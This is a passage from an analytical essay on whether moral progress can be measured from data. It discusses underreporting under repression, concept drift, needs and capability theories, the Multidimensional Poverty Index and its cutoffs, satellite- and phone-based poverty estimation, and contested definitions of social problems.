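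In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen cites a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers near Calcutta described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen had good reason to doubt that the widows were healthier, since women in the region generally received less food and medical care. We can't tell from the survey alone whether the widows had stopped noticing their illnesses or thought it improper to mention them. Either way, a program that measured need by self-reports would have sent nearly all the help to the men.

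Martha Nussbaum makes a similar argument about Indian women who depend heavily on men and often suffer domestic violence. As Lukes summarizes it, some lack any sense of being wronged and regard their situation as normal. Scott's objection applies here too, because a woman who knows she is badly treated may still tell an interviewer that she is content if her husband might overhear.

Elster suggests that if someone is free to have a thing and still doesn't want it, necessity can't have shaped that preference. Suppose women in a village say they don't want paid work. If a safe workshop opens nearby and many apply, their earlier answers were a poor guide to what they wanted. If few apply, we have better evidence that they meant what they said, although they may still be under pressure at home. An AI system could look for such natural experiments in past data by checking how demand changed after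 an option became available, but it couldn't do this for options that nobody has ever offered.

### Reporting that rises with trust

When institutions become more responsive, more people think it worth reporting a wrong. India provides unusually good evidence, because a 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of local government seats for women and the states carried it out at different times. *The Power of Political Voice* (Iyer, Mani and colleagues, 2012) found that recorded crimes against women rose by 46 per cent after the change. It attributes the increase mainly to women reporting more crimes and the police recording more of them, rather than to more violence.

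This is a real example of the reforming society described at the start of this section. If actual crimes had fallen by 20 per cent while the combined chance of a crime being voiced and recorded rose by 46 per cent, recorded crimes would still have risen by about 17 per cent.

Health data show the same pattern. Sen (2002), in *Health: perception versus observation*, points out that people in Kerala live longer than people in other Indian states but report more illness, while people in Bihar die much younger and report little illness. Education and access to doctors help people recognize an illness as treatable.

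People may also report less crime when their trust in the police falls. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) estimated that Milwaukee residents made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls in the year after newspapers reported that police had beaten an unarmed Black man. Zoorob (2020) reanalysed the calls and disputed the finding, which Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk defended. The Indian study is stronger evidence, but if the Milwaukee estimate is even roughly right, the city would have looked safer after this violence to anyone judging by the number of emergency calls.

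Comparing less serious offences with those that are hard to hide can help separate changes in reporting from changes in actual harm. If reported assaults on women rise while killings of women fall, better reporting is a likely explanation for the rise. But the comparison fails for wrongs such as insult or unfair dismissal, which have no counterpart that is as hard to hide as a killing.

### When a problem becomes rare

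People may also widen their idea of a problem as the clear cases disappear. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. About half of the dots were blue throughout for one group, while for the other the share fell after the first 200 dots and ended at 6 per cent. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

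The effect persisted when the researchers warned volunteers that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered money for consistent answers. It reversed when blue dots became more common. The effect also appeared in judgments closer to morality. Volunteers who saw fewer and fewer threatening faces began to see neutral faces as threatening. Others read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided which ones an ethics board should allow. As unethical proposals became rarer, these volunteers rejected ones they would have accepted before.

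Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect and shown some of its limits. Devine and colleagues (2022) had 419 young women judge pictures of bodies, and as thin bodies became more common, the women called more of the other bodies overweight. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, replicated the result with dots, but only when people got no feedback. When volunteers learned after each answer whether they had been right, rare targets made them more reluctant to say they had seen one. People seldom find out whether a moral judgement was right, so moral judgements probably resemble the version without feedback. These experiments took place in single sessions, so they can't show how much a society's standards drift over decades.

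The drift would make complaints understate progress. Suppose a town has 60 severe and 30 moderate cases of bullying a year, and people complain only about the severe ones. After a campaign, there are 20 severe cases and still 30 moderate ones, but people now complain about both. Severe bullying has fallen by two thirds, but complaints have fallen by only a sixth, from 60 to 50.

A language model could help by applying one written definition to every complaint, without data on how common such complaints have become. That would keep severe cases comparable over time. But a fixed definition also leaves out what people have learned since it was written. Until 1991, English law did not generally treat a husband who forced his wife to have sex as a rapist. A program using the 1980 definition would never count these rapes.

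Levari and colleagues recognize that widening a concept is sometimes sensible. A shopper should call a speckled banana ripe when there are no yellow ones, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Their experiments show that people can widen a concept without having learned anything about it. They don't show that this happened with marital rape. Campaigners gave reasons for counting it as rape that didn't depend on how common other rapes were. Someone has to judge the reasons for a wider definition to tell whether people learned something. The safest course for a program is to publish one series with the old definition and one with the new.

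### Correcting for repression

One solution is to read conflict together with measures of repression and of people's freedom to complain. With the right figures, dividing recorded conflict by the chances that a problem is voiced and recorded gives the number of problems. In the three-factor model, this correctly gives 100 problems at the start, 100 after repression and 50 after reform.

However, small errors in estimating the share of problems people voice matter most where repression is worst. If the researchers thought people in the repressive society voiced 10 per cent of their problems instead of 5 per cent, they would estimate 50 problems instead of 100, and the society would look as good as the reformed one. The same error of 5 percentage points in the reformed society would change its estimate only from 50 to about 44.

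Existing datasets can show that one country is more repressive than another, but none records what share of grievances goes unspoken. The Political Terror Scale rates countries from 1 to 5, based on annual reports by Amnesty International and other organizations. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks experts to rate how freely people can discuss politics.

Human rights scores may also suffer from widening standards. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that monitors had become better at finding abuses and stricter about what counted as one, so scores stayed flat while governments improved. His statistical model allowed for this and showed a rising trend. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replied that the trend came almost entirely from data on rare mass killings. When they replaced the data on torture,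 political imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers, the trend stayed the same. When they gave every kind of abuse a similar influence, the improvement disappeared. The scores are meant to correct the conflict data, but how to interpret them is still disputed.

A more modest repair uses only the direction of change.

| | Freedom to complain rises | Freedom to complain falls |
|---|---|---|
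| Recorded conflict falls | Problems have probably decreased | No conclusion |
| Recorded conflict rises | No conclusion | Problems have probably increased |

Both societies in the opening example fall in the "no conclusion" box. The repair stops a program from counting repression as progress, but it can't show that the reform worked. Showing that would take evidence that doesn't depend on people speaking up, such as deaths from treatable diseases. Even the encouraging box can mislead, because people who have come to accept their position may be free to complain but see nothing to complain about.

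The repair also depends on a moral judgement. In a village where people think it shameful to take a neighbour to court and let the elders settle quarrels in private, few disputes would be recorded. One designer may see people who are afraid to defy the elders, and lower the village's score for freedom. Another may see a way of keeping the peace that works and takes little effort, which is what morality is for on the cost reading of Kitcher's theory. The two designers could agree on how often villagers complain and what happens to those who do, and still disagree about whether the low count needs correcting.

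Designers must also decide whether freedom to complain is only a tool for interpreting other data or part of progress itself. If they treat it only as a tool, a society that solved the same problems without letting anyone speak would score just as well. Counting it as part of progress gives weight to a liberty that some moral traditions rank below harmony or obedience. Good reasons for valuing that liberty include Coser's point that rulers who silence complaints don't learn what is going wrong. But this point supports free complaint as a means of solving problems, and it would no longer apply if a ruler could find every problem by surveillance.

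## Can unmet need be measured without a theory of the good life?

Indicators of unmet need don't depend on people speaking up, so they avoid much of the trouble with counting protests and fit the failure reading of Kitcher's theory. They also seem to require few philosophical assumptions, since people who disagree about God, marriage and the best way to live can still agree that a child with cholera needs treatment.

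### Why need looks more objective than desire

Whether people need something depends on what will happen to them without it, while whether they want it depends on what they think and feel. A man with undiagnosed diabetes may need insulin without ever having heard of it. Needs also seem to give other people a reason to act. If a woman with a migraine needs a painkiller, that is a fact about her and a reason to give her one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes needs as a bridge between "is" and "ought", which makes them attractive to anyone who hopes to compute moral progress from facts.

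The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that "she needs X" is always short for "she needs X in order to do Y", and that only Y matters morally. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but nobody has a reason to give him one. David Wiggins replied that for some needs, the word "need" already includes the purpose, which is to avoid harm. He calls a need vital if going without would be bad for the person, the need is hard to change, and hardly anything else would do instead. Food is a vital need, but bread is not, because rice would do instead.

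This definition depends heavily on the idea of harm. Colton, in *To Have a Need*, accepts that needs are roughly what people require to avoid harm, but argues that philosophers have not clearly explained what harm is. He adds that people also need whatever reduces danger. Suppose 1,000 homes have no smoke alarm and two burn down in a year. An indicator based on injuries would count at most two households as in need, while on Colton's account all 1,000 needed an alarm.

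Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to define serious harm without describing a good life. They argued that people need physical health and autonomy to take part in any way of life, where autonomy means the mental competence to deliberate and choose. A monk and a stockbroker want different lives, but neither can live the life he wants if he is too ill to get up or too confused to make a decision. They also listed intermediate needs that serve these two, including nutritious food, clean water, protective housing, health care, education, physical security and close relationships, and suggested statistics for checking whether these needs are met.

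Autonomy may look like a specifically liberal value, since some communities raise their daughters to obey and would not agree that everybody needs to choose for themselves. Doyal and Gough have a fair reply, which is that they require only the competence to choose. Even a nun who vows obedience needs that competence, because she has to understand her vow.

The theory runs into more trouble when it becomes specific. Needs theorists separate needs from satisfiers, the particular things that meet a need in a particular place. Everyone needs protection from the environment, but people in the Arctic need warm clothing and people in malarial regions need mosquito nets. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, an essay that shares its title with Doyal and Gough's book, points out that relativists object less to the general claim that everyone needs to avoid serious harm than to specific claims about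 what a need consists of or which goods would meet it everywhere. But a theory that avoids those specific claims gives policymakers little help, because they need such details to design a program.

### Four answers about one family

Jonathan Bradshaw's *A Taxonomy of Social Need* (1972) distinguishes four meanings of need. Normative need is a shortfall from a standard that experts have set. Felt need is what people say they lack when asked. Expressed need is what they have requested. Comparative need exists when people go without a service that others in similar circumstances receive.

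Suppose a widow and her two teenage sons live in one room. The city's housing standard requires at least two bedrooms for a family like hers. She finds the room cramped and would like to move, but she has never applied for a city flat because she has heard that the waiting list is hopeless. The city gives its flats only to families with a baby or a disabled member, so no family like hers has one.

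| Kind of need | Where a program would look | Is the family in need? |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Housing inspections | Yes |
| Felt | A survey of residents | Yes |
| Expressed | The waiting list | No |
| Comparative | Records of who has a city flat | No |

If the city gave flats to a few widows with teenage sons, she would have a comparative need even though her own room had not changed. Many AI systems learn from past decisions, and one trained on the city's existing housing records would be estimating comparative need. It would pass over her for the same reason the officials did.

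An indicator with a fixed list and cutoff measures normative need. It can find people who don't complain or apply, including those whose preferences have adapted to deprivation, but it relies on experts. Doyal, in *Thinking about Human Need*, acknowledges that people seeking power have committed moral outrages while claiming to know what others need, and that many thinkers have therefore given up on universal needs, though he has not. Publishing the list at least lets the people being assessed see what the experts assumed.

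### How the global poverty index works

The best-known list of this kind is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with a research centre at Oxford. It uses household surveys to check for ten deprivations. The definitions below come from UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) and, for housing and assets, from its *MPI 2025 FAQs* (2025).

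| Dimension | Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | Any member under 70 who was measured is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Health | Child mortality | A child under 18 has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | No member who is old enough has completed six years | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | A child who should be in the first eight classes is not at school | 1/6 |
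| Living standards | Cooking fuel | It cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Sanitation | Its toilet falls below the UN standard, or other households share it | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Drinking water | It has no safe source, or the round trip takes 30 minutes or more | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Electricity | It has none | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Housing | The floor is of natural materials, or the roof or walls are rudimentary | 1/18 |
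| Living standards | Assets | It has no car or truck and at most one item from a list that includes a radio, a phone and a bicycle | 1/18 |

Adding up the weights of a household's deprivations gives its deprivation score, which every member shares. Anyone with a score of at least one third is poor. The index then combines two figures:

MPI = headcount (the share of people who are poor) × intensity (the average score of the poor)

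UNDP's *Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) reports a headcount of 18.3 per cent and an intensity of 48.5 per cent for all the countries covered, which multiply to give an MPI of 0.089. The 2026 edition puts the headcount at 18.9 per cent, or 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries. More than half of the poor are children. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 51.4 per cent of people are poor.

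UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the number of poor people rose in 2026 by 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis, the first rise since the index began in 2010. But 15.8 million of that increase came from new population estimates for 95 countries that had no new surveys. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people in poverty fell while the number rose, because the population grew faster than poverty declined. We cannot tell from the survey data whether that was progress, because the answer depends on whether we care more about a person's chance of being poor or about how many people are poor.

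The weights also involve judgements. The index's designers gave health, education and living standards equal weight because they considered them of "roughly equal normative importance", according to their explanation reproduced by Our World in Data. As a result, a child's death adds 1/6 to a family's score, as much as a lack of electricity, a dirt floor and a wood stove combined.

The Multidimensional Poverty Index treats the household as a unit, which hides much of what would matter to a theory of moral progress. If a husband finished primary school and his wife never went, the index does not count the household as deprived in years of schooling. UNDP acknowledges that inequality within households may be severe and that the index cannot capture it. If nobody in a household was eligible to be weighed and measured, the index counts everyone in it as adequately nourished, which UNDP calls a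 strong assumption.

Gaps in the surveys also change what the index measures. When one indicator is missing, its weight passes to the others in the same dimension. Uzbekistan's survey had no data on nutrition, so child mortality carried the full one-third weight of health, and a family that had lost a child counted as poor whatever else it had. With complete data, the death alone would have given the family a score of 1/6, below the 20 per cent at which the index classes people as vulnerable to poverty. In Afghanistan, the 2022/2023 survey gives a poverty rate of 64.9 per cent with all the available indicators, but 52.2 per cent in the series that UNDP adjusts for comparison with an earlier, less complete survey.

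### How a cutoff can reverse a ranking

Suppose two societies have ten people each. In society A, five people have deprivation scores of 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.6, and the other five have no deprivations. In society B, three people each have a score of 0.5, and the other seven have no deprivations.

With the usual cutoff of one third, four people in A are poor and their average score is 0.475, so the index is 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.19. In B, three people are poor with an average score of 0.5, so the index is 0.15. Raising the cutoff to one half leaves two of the four in A and all three in B counted as poor.

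| Poverty cutoff | Society A | Society B | Which is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.15 | A |
| One third | 0.19 | 0.15 | A |
| One half | 0.115 | 0.15 | B |
| 0.55 | 0.115 | 0 | A |

B is worse only for cutoffs above 0.4 and up to 0.5. A designer who tested only cutoffs of one third and 0.55 would miss this reversal and conclude that the ranking was robust.

Real countries can change places in the same way. In UNDP's 2025 data, Malawi has a slightly higher MPI than Senegal, 0.231 against 0.226, and a larger share of poor people. But Senegal has a larger share of people with scores of at least one half, 22.7 per cent against 17.5 per cent. The surveys were about three years apart. UNDP does not rank countries by the index, partly because survey dates differ, but anyone who tracks progress with a single number will be tempted to.

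A cutoff also affects which people one must help to improve the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of two hungry people, one short of 1,000 kilocalories a day and the other short of 500, with only 600 to share. Giving the second person 500 halves the number of hungry people but leaves the first still 900 short. Sharing the food so that each is 450 short seems fairer to many people, but both would still be hungry, so the headcount would not fall.

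Multiplying by intensity gives some credit for helping the worst off, but much less than for moving someone across the poverty line. Suppose two families of the same size, one with a score of 6/18 and the other with 12/18, each get a clean stove. The first family drops to 5/18 and no longer counts as poor, so its entire 6/18 comes off the total. The second drops to 11/18, which takes only 1/18 off the total. The index falls six times as much when a government gives the stove to the family that needs less help. Designers could avoid this by counting every deprivation without a poverty cutoff, but then a comfortable family that likes to cook over wood would add to the country's measured poverty.

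Changing the list can matter even more than changing the cutoff. Ethiopia looks much poorer than Malawi on the MPI, with 68.7 per cent of people in poverty against 49.9 per cent. But Malawi looks much poorer by the share of people living on less than $3 a day, with 75.4 per cent against 38.6 per cent. The World Bank includes income in its own index. *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure* (Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the index's three dimensions as money, education and basic infrastructure, so health has no separate dimension. UNDP leaves income out, partly because including it could count the same deprivation twice. Both choices are reasonable, and a program that used either index would also be adopting that index's choice about income.

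### Estimating poverty from space, phones and text

Household surveys are slow and expensive, and some countries go many years without one, so researchers have trained models to estimate poverty from existing data. They usually start with villages where surveyors have recorded what people own. A model learns which features of a satellite image, such as metal roofs and paved roads, go with higher wealth, and then estimates wealth in villages that nobody has surveyed.

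*Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (Jean, Burke and colleagues, 2016) made the method famous. Its model explained up to 75 per cent of the local variation in economic conditions across five African countries. Phone records came into use for aid during the pandemic, when Togo used a model to identify poor people from their phone use and paid them cash. According to *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022), this approach wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer people than the government's alternative, which was to choose recipients by area. It would have wrongly excluded 9 to 35 per cent more people than methods based on a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

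A larger trial in Bangladesh gave a similar result. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to find the poorest 22,000 of 106,000 households, who were to receive $300 each. The methods were phone records, nominations by neighbours, and a proxy means test, in which surveyors ask about things that are easy to check, such as a family's size and belongings. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but phone records were better value for national programmes because visiting millions of homes costs so much. An official may reasonably accept more errors to reach more people, but that doesn't justify the same errors in an indicator of progress, which could miss the same people's needs every year.

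Some of those people are easy to identify. In Togo, applicants needed a SIM card and a voter card, so the programme could miss people with neither, however accurate the model was. A woman who shares her husband's phone leaves no record of her own. People can also learn which phone habits make them more likely to qualify, and buy less airtime during the assessment.

*Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping* (Murugaboopathy, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) estimated household wealth in African neighbourhoods from satellite images and text. In places the model had not seen, images alone accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in wealth, and images and text together for 77 per cent. Surprisingly, descriptions that a language model wrote from only a place and a date helped more than text that an AI agent had found on the web. Such descriptions are useful for filling in a map but worrying for anyone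 tracking change, because what a model learned about a district in training reflects its past, and its description would probably be the same if the district's main employer had closed last month.

A model that estimates wealth accurately overall can still seriously overestimate the wealth of the poorest. Models trained to minimize their average error tend to pull extreme cases towards the middle, a problem that Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) try to correct in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. Suppose three villages have true wealth scores of 10, 50 and 90, and a model estimates 25, 50 and 75. The model ranks the villages correctly, but if the poverty line is 20, it misses the one village that is poor.

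The usual way of checking these models may also overstate their accuracy or mislead in other ways. Researchers typically compare a model's estimates with survey figures for small areas, which are imprecise because each is based on few households. In *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning* (2025), Corral, Henderson and Segovia avoided this problem by treating a very large Mexican survey as if it were a census, which gave them true poverty rates for comparison. The method closest to common practice, which used only public geographic data, performed poorly and was no better than older techniques for choosing whom to help. Models with richer data did as well as the traditional methods.

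Even an excellent model of this kind estimates wealth, which is only loosely related to need. A family may go hungry after a failed harvest while living under the same metal roof as last year. The models also depend on the surveys they seem to replace. Much of the African training data comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, and the United States, long their main funder, cut off the money in early 2025. Without new surveys, nobody can check whether a model's estimates are still accurate.

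### Are some needs beyond dispute?

Nearly every philosopher's list of basic needs includes some form of food, physical safety and treatment for curable illness. Hardly any moral tradition holds that it is good for children to starve or die of measles. An AI system that tracked only these needs would rely on a theory of the good life so minimal that almost everyone accepts it.

Even here, people agree less once needs compete with other things they value. The philosopher James Griffin imagines a group of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment, which would improve their health, and an extension to their library. Health is a need and the library only a want, but they care more about the library, and Griffin thinks it would be odd to insist on the equipment. A harder case is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion and dies. She agrees that people need medical treatment,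 but not that this need comes before obedience to God. Measuring unmet need by the death rate from treatable conditions would count her death as her society's failure.

The list of needs also gets longer as societies change. David Miller distinguishes basic needs, which people have everywhere, from societal needs, which they must meet to live decently in their own society. Food is a basic need, while literacy is a societal need in a technologically advanced country. Suppose 20 families in a town were short of food in 1990. Today only five are, but another 60 have no internet access and can't apply for jobs without it. Unmet need has fallen by three quarters on the old list and more than tripled on the new one. Miller thinks societal needs are just as objective as basic ones, and he may be right, but the program still has to choose a list.

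Recognition, privacy and religious life are much more contentious. David Braybrooke includes social acceptance and recognition on his list because he thinks people need them to fill the four roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. But recognition has to come from other people, and giving it can conflict with their religious beliefs in a way that letting a hungry family eat does not. A same-sex couple may suffer real harm when their neighbours refuse to regard them as married, while the neighbours believe it would be wrong to do so.

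Wiggins's test does not settle these cases, because people disagree about what counts as harm. If a town refuses a religious minority land for a cemetery, believers may think the dead suffer, while a secular official sees a disappointed preference. A family whose ancestors all slept in one room may see no harm in a lack of privacy, while a visitor from a richer country may be appalled. But privacy can also protect undisputed needs. For example, women may risk assault on the way to a shared toilet. The MPI already counts sharing a toilet with another household as a deprivation, and someone could defend that on grounds of hygiene, safety or dignity.

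Leaving out all the disputed needs would not make an index neutral. A government that fed, housed and vaccinated everybody while banning a minority's worship would get a perfect score, and the minority would be right to say that the index was biased towards the government. An index of undisputed needs is a good measure of one part of progress, as long as nobody treats a high score as a judgment of the whole society.

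### What people are able to do and be

The capability approach, which Amartya Sen began and Martha Nussbaum developed, offers another way to handle such disagreements. It separates functionings, which are things people do or are, such as being well nourished, from capabilities, which are the functionings they could achieve if they chose. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) repeats the standard example of two people who have gone without food, one fasting and one starving. Their bodies may be in the same state, but only the one fasting could eat. The Jehovah's Witness could have had a transfusion, so on this approach her death does not show that she lacked access to medical care.

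The approach also explains why handing out goods is not enough. A bicycle gives someone in the Netherlands far more freedom than it gives someone in a desert with no roads. Researchers use the term "conversion factors" for whatever helps or hinders people in using a good, including the terrain, their own abilities and the customs around them.

But there are too many capabilities to count without choosing among them, and some, such as being able to become a hitman, do not improve a society when more people have them. Nussbaum therefore lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment, and argues that a life without them is not worthy of human dignity. The list covers religion through the freedom to practise it, and recognition through protection from humiliation. She thinks a society that overrides these liberties has given its members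 "a merely animal level of satisfaction".

Nussbaum calls her approach "evaluative and ethical from the start" and does not claim to derive this list from the facts of human nature. That is more candid than presenting a list of needs as fact, but it means that measuring progress with her list requires moral assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that switching from needs to capabilities still leaves the difficult work of deciding what people must have. Once the capability approach picks out a short list of basic capabilities, it largely converges with the needs approach. Ratti and Graves add that Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee everyone a threshold level of each capability but does not make clear where the threshold lies. The choice of threshold can change which country is ahead, as in the example of the two ten-person societies.

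Freedom to choose is not always what matters. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a village that gets clean water for the first time. There is no reason to keep the polluted well open just to give the villagers a choice. Young children cannot meaningfully choose to fast, so for them it makes sense to measure whether they are fed.

Capabilities are hard to measure in adults because surveys mostly record what happened and seldom what else could have happened. UNDP admits that its indicators may not reflect capabilities, and it left out empowerment because too few surveys cover it. An AI system could fill some of the gap by combining medical records with maps, prices and laws to estimate what options people had. Suppose 100 sick women in a district did not see a doctor. Of these, 40 lived too far from a clinic, 25 could not afford the fee, 15 had husbands who forbade it, and 20 preferred a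 traditional healer. A measure of functionings would count all 100 as untreated, while a measure of capabilities would count only the 80 who could not have seen a doctor. Someone who believes that a wife should obey her husband might accept these figures and still say that only 65 women lacked anything they were owed.

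## Does deciding what counts as a problem bring contested values back in?

In the district where 100 sick women did not see a doctor, people could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the 15 women whose husbands forbade it had been wronged. Critics of the problem-solving view think it can't avoid such disagreements. We can set out their objection as an argument:

1. A condition is a problem only if it goes against something that somebody values.
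2. Anyone who builds an indicator of problems solved must therefore rely on values to decide which conditions to include.
3. People disagree about many of these values, and more facts would not end the disagreement.
4. So an indicator of problems solved takes a side in disputes about values.
5. The problem-solving view was supposed to let people measure moral progress without taking a side in those disputes.
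6. So the view cannot do what it was supposed to do.

The first premise is hard to deny, since a flood that would trouble nobody in an empty valley is a disaster if people have homes there. The other steps are more open to question. Step 4 follows only if the indicator relies on at least one of the disputed values, so a designer might avoid that conclusion by using only values that everyone shares. Dewey wanted to do without a fixed ideal but never promised to do without values, so premise 5 fits people who hope to compute progress from data better than it fits him.

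Values can enter at three points, and an indicator's designer may handle one well and another badly. Suppose dust from a cement works makes people cough. Someone has to decide whether to count only the villagers' trouble or also that of the migrant workers who sleep beside the kiln, or of the cattle that graze downwind. They also have to decide whether to describe the problem as air pollution, bad planning that put houses too close, or a shortage of doctors. Finally, they have to decide how urgent it is compared with the unemployment that closing the works would cause.

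### One statistic and three problems

Roth, who treats resolved problems as the units of moral progress, uses teenage pregnancy to show how much depends on how a problem is described. Three observers may all call it a problem and quote the same figure, but each has a different problem in mind. The first works in public health and worries about medical risks to young mothers and their babies. The second is a traditionalist who thinks it wrong to have children outside marriage. The third cares about social justice and objects that young mothers end up poor because schools and employers do so little for them.

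Imagine a city with these figures for two successive years:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All teenage pregnancies | 200 | 180 |
| Girls under 16, who face the greatest medical risks | 20 | 25 |
| Unmarried girls | 150 | 120 |
| Girls who left school because they had no childcare | 90 | 110 |

The total fell by 10 per cent, so a program that tracked it would report progress. The traditionalist would agree, since pregnancies among unmarried girls fell by 20 per cent. The other two would say things had got worse. Better data would not resolve their disagreement, because all four rows are already correct.

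The observers would also disagree about remedies. Free contraceptives at school clinics might please the public-health worker and appal the traditionalist, who would think the city was encouraging what he objects to. If more of the girls married before giving birth, his problem would shrink, but the births would be no safer. If the city paid for childcare, the third observer's problem would shrink even if just as many girls became pregnant.

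### The modest proposal

Roth considers an objection to her theory in the style of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), whose narrator recommends that poor Irish families sell their babies as food. If the problem is that too many teenagers get pregnant, a government could make contraception compulsory. The number of pregnancies would drop almost to zero, and anyone who equates progress with solving problems would seem to have to call this progress.

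People have suggested milder versions in earnest. In December 1990, days after US regulators approved the contraceptive implant Norplant, an editorial in the Philadelphia Inquirer proposed offering poor women more welfare money if they used it. The newspaper soon apologized.

Roth replies that a solution must respect the values that made the matter a problem. People who worry about teenage pregnancy for the girls' sake want them to be healthy and able to direct their own lives. A government that forced contraceptive implants on them would reduce pregnancies without solving the problem, because it would take away some of the control over their lives that it had set out to protect.

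This works well against anyone who shares those concerns, but less well against a finance minister who cares only about the cost of supporting young mothers. He could impose contraception without violating any value that made the matter a problem for him. Roth can answer that a resolution has to take proper account of every relevant value, including the girls' own. But this treats the girls' values as relevant whether or not the minister cares about them, which is a judgement about whose trouble counts. Her answer to a difficulty at the second entry point therefore depends on a judgement already made at the first.

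A designer could act on Roth's reply by publishing the pregnancy rate together with the number of girls who used contraception against their will. This would expose the abuse she describes, but someone would have to foresee each new way of lowering the pregnancy rate by mistreating people.

### Who turns a condition into a problem?

Sociologists noticed long ago that harm alone does not make something a social problem. In the 1920s, Clarence Case and Lawrence Frank argued that people's value judgements mattered as much as the conditions they complained about. *Social Problems as Collective Behavior* (1971), by Herbert Blumer, built a theory on this idea, holding that a social problem exists only once a society recognizes it. Blumer observed that racial injustice in the United States had been far worse in the 1920s and 1930s than when he was writing, yet sociologists had shown little interest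 in it until the school desegregation ruling of 1954 and the riots of the 1960s. In his account, people first have to raise an issue, then get others to accept it as a fit subject for public debate, then mobilize. Officials then adopt a plan, which usually changes as other people carry it out. Many harmful conditions never get past the first or second stage.

Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse went further in *Constructing Social Problems* (1977), defining social problems as the activities of people who make complaints and claims about some supposed condition. Miller (2018) explains in *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems* that these people call on society to manage the condition or get rid of it. The condition doesn't have to be real, so villagers who demand action against witches have a social problem in this sense. A village with slowly poisoned wells doesn't have one until somebody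 complains.

In *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On* (2018), Schneider contrasts the theory with the dominant tradition, in which sociologists themselves use the term "social problem" to pass judgement. In Spector and Kitsuse's theory, a sociologist who calls teenage pregnancy a social problem is making a claim, just as a traditionalist or a public-health worker would be, and has no special authority over the values involved. Schneider argues that the theory is still radical compared with most of what sociologists write on the subject.

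In 1985, Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch found a weakness in Spector and Kitsuse's approach. Spector and Kitsuse had written that officials changed their minds about whether marijuana was addictive while the drug stayed the same. But saying that the drug stayed the same is also a claim about a condition, and they did not examine it the way they examined other people's claims. It is very hard to show that people's definitions have changed without assuming that something else has not.

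Designers of indicators must likewise choose whether to count claims or conditions. A program that counts claims measures public attention, so it would miss the problems of enslaved people whose complaints nobody printed. To count conditions instead, the designers must decide for themselves which ones are harmful. An AI system that learned what a problem is from newspapers and parliamentary debates would in effect be counting claims. It would over-represent the troubles of people with money and education, who find it easier to get through Blumer's early stages.

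### When the remedy shapes the problem

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called most public policy problems "wicked", meaning tricky. They called equations and chess puzzles "tame", because anyone can state such a problem completely before trying to solve it. People might blame street crime on too few police, too many guns, or too few opportunities for the young, and each explanation points to a different remedy. Rittel and Webber thought people choose the explanation that seems most plausible to them and fits what they intend to do. Planners therefore can't describe a wicked problem first and look for solutions afterwards, because describing it already commits them to a kind of solution.

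They also doubted that planners can learn by trial and error. Dewey's ice-cream eater could try one remedy and go back to another, but a city cannot build a motorway to test it and then put everything back, because by then families have moved and shops have closed. Planners also never reach a point where a wicked problem is plainly finished, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

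Some social problems have a clear end, so they are not wicked and can be listed once they are solved. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and people with very different values agree that it is gone. Crime is harder to assess because people also disagree about what the problem is. For example, people who think there were too many arrests for drug possession would welcome a fall in that number, but those who think there were too many drugs would see it as bad news.

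The Australian political theorist Carol Bacchi works backwards from a policy, first asking what it represents the problem to be. If a government tries to get more women into senior jobs by offering them training courses, it treats women's lack of training as the problem and does not address how employers decide whom to promote. Bacchi also asks what the policy takes for granted, what it leaves out, and whom it harms.

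Her method reveals that the city's figures on teenage pregnancy count only girls and don't show how many of the fathers were adult men who had abused a child. If the city added that number, it would have to reclassify some public-health cases as crimes, and it might send detectives as well as nurses.

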